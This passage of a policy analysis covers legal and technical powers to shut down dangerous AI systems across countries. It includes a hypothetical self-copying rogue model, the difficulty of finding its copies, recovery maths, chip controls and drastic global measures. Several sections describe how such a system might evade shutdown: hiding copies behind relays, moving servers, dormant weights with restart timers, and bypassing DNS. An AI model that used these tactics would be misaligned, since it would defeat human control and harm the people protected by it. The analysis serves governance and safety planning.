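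The UK government rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a good reason not to expect a British switch to give much protection against foreign models, but a weaker reason for Britain to have no clear power to shut down a dangerous system running within its borders.

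The government later moved towards regulating AI through the same bill, though not towards a kill switch. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. A foreign developer could be covered because a British energy company used its model. Smith does not describe a power to order a shutdown. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

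### Withdrawal from the European market

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. National authorities have a separate power to order companies to correct, withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk.

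The Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, but a developer that withdraws a model from the European market does not have to stop running it elsewhere. Companies already treat regions differently. Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. An EU withdrawal would therefore probably affect the rest of the world less than the directive to Anthropic did.

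From December 2027 at the earliest, the Act will also require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them. This requirement does not by itself give an outside authority the right to stop a system.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve, or when the system can restart. H.R. 9917 would deal with preservation but not set conditions for restarting.

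A legal power would not be enough by itself. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, economic and social harms mostly continued because nobody had the legal or institutional authority to intervene. For AI agents and physical harms, the technical means to stop the system were more often missing. The 80% figure may be too high, because people are less likely to report a system that someone stopped before it did much damage.

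Perez wants companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could interrupt it. He would also give authorities emergency power over infrastructure, which could extend to the cloud companies that H.R. 9917 probably doesn't cover. He would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence that a shutdown order must be based on.

### Abuse and mistaken shutdowns

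Thierer thinks it very unlikely that the government could use H.R. 9917 quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and more likely that officials would misuse it. He also worries that companies would do just enough to satisfy the law instead of competing to be safer. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues instead that customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can shut it down.

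The Anthropic case gives critics some reason to worry about misuse, since the government withheld its evidence and customers lost access for more than two weeks. But it also shows that the government can cut off a model without a kill-switch law. H.R. 9917 would at least make officials identify an incident and defend their decision in court. It would leave the export-control power in place, though, so officials could still use that instead and face fewer requirements.

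The US bill and Sobel's amendment offer different safeguards:

| | H.R. 9917 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with steps to arrange a debate |
| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | High Court, if officials use their enforcement powers |
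| Compensation | None mentioned | The High Court can order it |
| Restarting | No conditions | Data centres must first report the incident and take steps to prevent another |

A petition to the Secretary of Homeland Security would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week without getting an answer. The company could go to the appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

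A mistaken shutdown could also endanger people who have nothing to do with the incident, such as patients in a hospital that relies on the model. H.R. 9917 would require the department, when it writes the rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to make companies move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill would give the hospital no right to contest the order. The hospital would depend on the developer to contest it, and on a working backup.

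## Stopping one AI system that runs in several countries

No government is known to have tried to shut down an AI system running in several countries, but a hypothetical case can show where an attempt would depend on foreign help. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, gives it tools for breaking into computers, and tells it to steal cryptocurrency and copy itself. Police arrest him, but he cannot recall the copies. By then forty are running, ten in each of four countries: the United States, Germany, a country that takes many months to answer requests for legal assistance, and one that refuses to help. Some run on hacked servers and others on servers they rented with stolen money.

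Hacking and theft are crimes almost everywhere, so dual criminality, at least, should not hold up requests for help.

### Finding the copies

A bank in Chicago notices the thefts first. It can examine its own computers without anyone's permission, and its logs record the addresses the intruder connected from. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggest tracing a rogue system through such addresses. They say tools for recognising AI-written text might also help, but warn that finding the copies could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

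The bank may not realise that the intruder is an AI. OpenAI took about four days to recognise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, even though it had records of what they had been doing. Nobody keeps such records for the forty copies.

The FBI then has to match the addresses to physical machines. In the United States, it can get the hosting companies' records with a warrant. American law also requires US providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad, so if an American company runs the data centre in Frankfurt, the FBI can find out who rents the server without asking Germany. A German hosting company doesn't have to give the FBI this data. Police in the slow state may tell the FBI informally who runs a server. In the refusing state, investigators have only what they can see from outside, such as traffic between servers there and networks elsewhere.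 If a copy there sends all its traffic through a relay in Germany, investigators may not know the copy exists.

German police can't act against copies of the AI system that they don't know about. The Budapest Convention allows American authorities to send them the addresses of those copies without waiting for a request, but doesn't require it.

### Whose consent each step needs

| Step | United States | Germany | Slow state | Refusing state |
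|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the server | A judge, for the hosting company's records | German authorities, unless an American company holds the records | Local police, who may help informally | No official help |
| Order the shutdown | A judge | A court, or a prosecutor in an emergency | The central authority and usually a court | The government, which refuses |
| Switch the server off | The FBI or the hosting company | German police or the hosting company | Local police or the hosting company | A hosting company willing to act on its own |
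| Preserve evidence | The judge, through the same warrant | German authorities, who must also agree to share it | Local authorities, who must also agree to share it | No official help |
| Check for survivors | Owners, hosting companies or a judge | The same, under German law | The same, under local law | Nobody can search; investigators can only watch from outside |

German prosecutors can open their own case once they have the addresses, and can order a seizure without a judge if waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the seizure. Germany and the United States could therefore probably be ready within days.

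They then have to decide whether to wait for the slow state. If they act first, the copies elsewhere may detect that the others have stopped answering and move to new servers. If they wait, the copies go on stealing and multiplying. A delay like the one in the Avalanche case would be much harder to justify against a system that was copying itself. Instead of waiting, they could send abuse complaints to hosting companies in the slow state on the day of the operation, which might stop some of the copies there.

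Switching a server off can destroy evidence. An AI copy's latest instructions and recent work may exist only in the server's working memory, which is erased when the power goes off. If the server is a rented virtual machine, the cloud company can usually pause it and save its memory and disk together. If it is a hacked physical server, investigators can first disconnect it from the network, so that the AI copy keeps running but can't reach other machines, and then save the memory.

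The most useful evidence in this case would be the addresses of other copies and the keys to their cryptocurrency wallets. The model's weights would matter less because anyone can download them. If the criminal had stolen a secret model from its developer, every evidence disk would hold a working copy, and police in several countries would have to keep those disks secure for years.

### Checking for survivors

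Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should neutralise an AI system, as well as contain it, before they lift emergency restrictions, because dormant copies could remain. He imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the model when controls seem to be easing. This is conjecture, and he expects such a scattered model would run very slowly. A simpler version, with the weights on one rented disk and a timer to restart the model, would need much less ingenuity.

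In the hypothetical case, police could watch the copies' wallets and redirect the domain the copies used for messages to a sinkhole. But a dormant copy might neither spend money nor send messages. Gruetzemacher also proposes restarting data centres in a "safe mode" until operators have checked them, which would work only where operators or governments agreed. The FBI could not honestly report that the system was gone if nobody had searched the state that refused.

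### Why removing most copies may not be enough

Suppose authorities remove a fraction *p* of the copies at once, and the rest then double every *d* days. If there were *N* copies before, there are *N* × (1 − *p*) × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. The number is back to *N* when:

*t* = *d* × log2(1/(1 − *p*))

| Share removed | Recovery time if copies double every day | Recovery time if copies double every 10 days |
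|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 10 days |
| 75% | 2 days | 20 days |
| 90% | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 99% | 6.6 days | 66 days |

These figures are illustrations. They assume that the survivors keep copying themselves at a steady rate, never run out of suitable machines and lose no more copies to the police. All of these assumptions favour the AI. Nobody has measured a doubling time outside a laboratory.

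If only the United States and Germany act, they remove 20 of the 40 copies, and the number returns to 40 after one doubling. If the slow state joins in time, the authorities remove 30, and the return to 40 takes two doublings.

Authorities could repeat the operation. By the same formula, if the copies double daily and each operation removes 90% of them, the number falls only if operations are less than 3.3 days apart. With a round every three days, the remaining tenth would multiply eightfold before the next round, so each round would start with 80% as many copies as the one before. But this works only if every copy is equally likely to be caught. In the hypothetical case, the ten copies in the refusing state survive every round and can keep installing new ones abroad, so repeated operations elsewhere would limit the damage without ending it.

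Getting every government to act on time is a separate problem, as it is with botnets. Suppose the copies are in five states, and the operation fails if any state refuses or acts late. If all five are willing and each independently has a 90% chance of acting in time, the operation succeeds with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. For a 90% chance overall, each state would have to be about 98% reliable. In practice the chances are not independent, since a leak could disrupt all five at once.

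### Where AI compute is and who controls it

The hardware is concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since, because countries have been building AI data centres quickly.

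Control of AI data centres is also concentrated. In June 2025 the New York Times published figures from Oxford University researchers, who counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. They found that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. A company in Seattle or Hangzhou may therefore control a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil, though the local government also has authority over it.

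A state with a small share of the world's compute could still keep the surviving copies running. Forty copies of a 1 TB model would need about 520 AI chips with 80 GB of memory each. The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues recorded had 200,000 chips.

### Acting through cloud and chip companies

American companies run much of the world's AI hardware, and a cloud company can switch off a customer's server in Frankfurt from an office in the United States, much as Anthropic could withdraw its models from users everywhere. So it is partly right that Washington could stop the system by giving these companies orders, without asking other governments.

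Suppose American companies run half of the affected servers in Germany and half of those in the slow state. Counting the ten copies in the United States, the American government could then remove 20 of the 40 copies without formal help from either country. The American and German police could remove the same number by working together. Using both approaches would remove 25 copies. The remaining 15, five in the slow state and all ten in the refusing state, are on servers that American companies don't run.

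Local law also limits what a cloud company can do. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. The case shows that a company may cut off a customer in one jurisdiction because of measures taken in another, and that the customer can challenge the decision in its own courts. A court would probably be less sympathetic to a customer who had rented a server with stolen money, but it might well listen to a business whose own server was cut off because someone had hacked it.

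Controlling chip supplies works much more slowly. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in other countries. US-headquartered companies are exempt, so American companies may end up running more of the AI hardware in those countries. That would let the US government do more through cloud companies.

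But refusing a licence doesn't affect chips that have already arrived, and it provokes retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

The most direct method would be a control inside the chip that let an authority disable it remotely. Barnett and colleagues assessed how ready various measures were in 2025:

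| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Restrict chips at the data centre, for example with a kill switch | High |
| Gather AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Verify a chip's location through its own hardware | Low |
| Restrict what a chip can do through its own hardware | Low |
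| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

"Low" means that a measure has no working prototype and that important parts of it remain undefined. Nearly all the measures rated "High" require access to the building or the owner's cooperation, and a state that refused to help would deny both. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

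Even if manufacturers built remote controls into every new chip, older chips without them would remain in use for years. Buyers who feared having their chips switched off could choose chips from elsewhere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy from Nvidia while it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Disabling a processor in another country would raise the same sovereignty problem as deleting malware there, and would do more damage to the owner's property.

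### Drastic measures and their costs

A government facing a far worse threat than forty copies of an AI committing theft might consider measures that affect the whole world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States might do alone and at short notice against a globally distributed AI that threatened humanity.

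| Measure | What the United States would need | How the AI might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land strongly | Buildings might protect its hardware |
| Withdrawal of internet routes | Control of nearly all the main backbone networks, most of them probably outside the United States | It might set up its own routes through smaller networks |
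| Shutdown of the domain name system's root servers | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | It could use numerical addresses |
| Disconnection of internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellite and private links would remain |
| An AI built to hunt the rogue AI | A program that can break into the same machines and win | It might outmatch a hunter that humans had restricted |

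A nuclear explosion at high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronic equipment. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field roughly tenfold, and many data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses would be more likely to damage power grids, which people also depend on, than data centres. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

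The root servers look like an easier target, since the three foreign operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the servers were shut down, lookups would continue at first because many other servers keep copies of the records, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. People would then lose access to websites and services they needed to organise a response, while a capable AI could have saved the numerical addresses it needed. An internet shutdown would also leave every existing copy of the AI in place, so someone would still have to find and remove them.

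Vermeer considers special-purpose AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. Besides the hunter, he discusses "digital vermin", self-replicating programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power. A program that could spread through the world's computers despite an AI's resistance could itself become impossible to stop. It would also alter machines in every country without permission, on a far larger scale than Retadup or PlugX.

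He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments would need rapid local and national action coordinated in advance. He reaches this pessimistic conclusion partly because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He thinks such measures would be better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify the target. But only the local authorities can peacefully cut power to a data centre abroad.

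### Proposals for acting together

Gruetzemacher's framework matches the response to the severity of the incident. Class 0 covers measures at a single data centre, such as isolating a system. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters, cutting network connections and coordinating with other countries. Class 2 means shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, which could itself cause a catastrophe. Class 1 would probably be the right response to the forty copies, since they are in four countries but don't justify cutting power to cities.

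He also distinguishes an AI that works against its operators from an accident in which many systems interact too fast for anyone to control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. The breakers would operate automatically at individual sites, nationally and internationally, and governments would agree beforehand on how to disconnect systems across borders. If someone tampered with a breaker, it would disconnect its systems by default. For a hostile AI, he wants officials to authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

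Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no single nation could manage a major, deeply entrenched incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. He also says that one of his framework's most significant limitations is that it doesn't discuss international coordination. The framework therefore doesn't settle who could trigger an international breaker, or what would happen if one government considered the alarm false. A government that expected to lose billions from a mistaken shutdown would want a veto, which would again let a single state refuse the shutdown.

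Barnett and colleagues concentrate on what governments should build before an emergency. In their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, governments wait until AI has caused serious harm and shut down the immediate threat. They then monitor computing power worldwide and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to build. Another plan would stop production of new AI chips, which are made in a few dozen advanced factories. Rival states could verify the halt relatively easily because the factories are large and expensive.

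The most practical of their proposals is to start tracking AI hardware internationally now, because tracking will become harder as the number of chips grows. In the hypothetical case, a register of chips would let investigators compare suspicious addresses with a list of buildings that could hold a large model. The register would help less with small models on gaming computers, and a state that didn't intend to cooperate would have little reason to report its chips accurately.

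### The US–China incident channel

The closest thing to an international alert system for AI is an agreement between the United States and China. After talks in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. In the quoted passages, neither government defines an incident or says who would answer an alert.

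On 10 November Bessent again said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. These reports do not show that the incident channel has opened or carried an alert.

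A working channel would still be valuable. If some of the forty copies were in China, American officials could send the addresses within hours, and could explain that an attack coming from American servers was not the government's doing. The Chinese authorities could then switch off the servers under their own law, but the published wording would not oblige them to act or to say whether they had.

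A binding duty to shut AI systems down seems unlikely soon. VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
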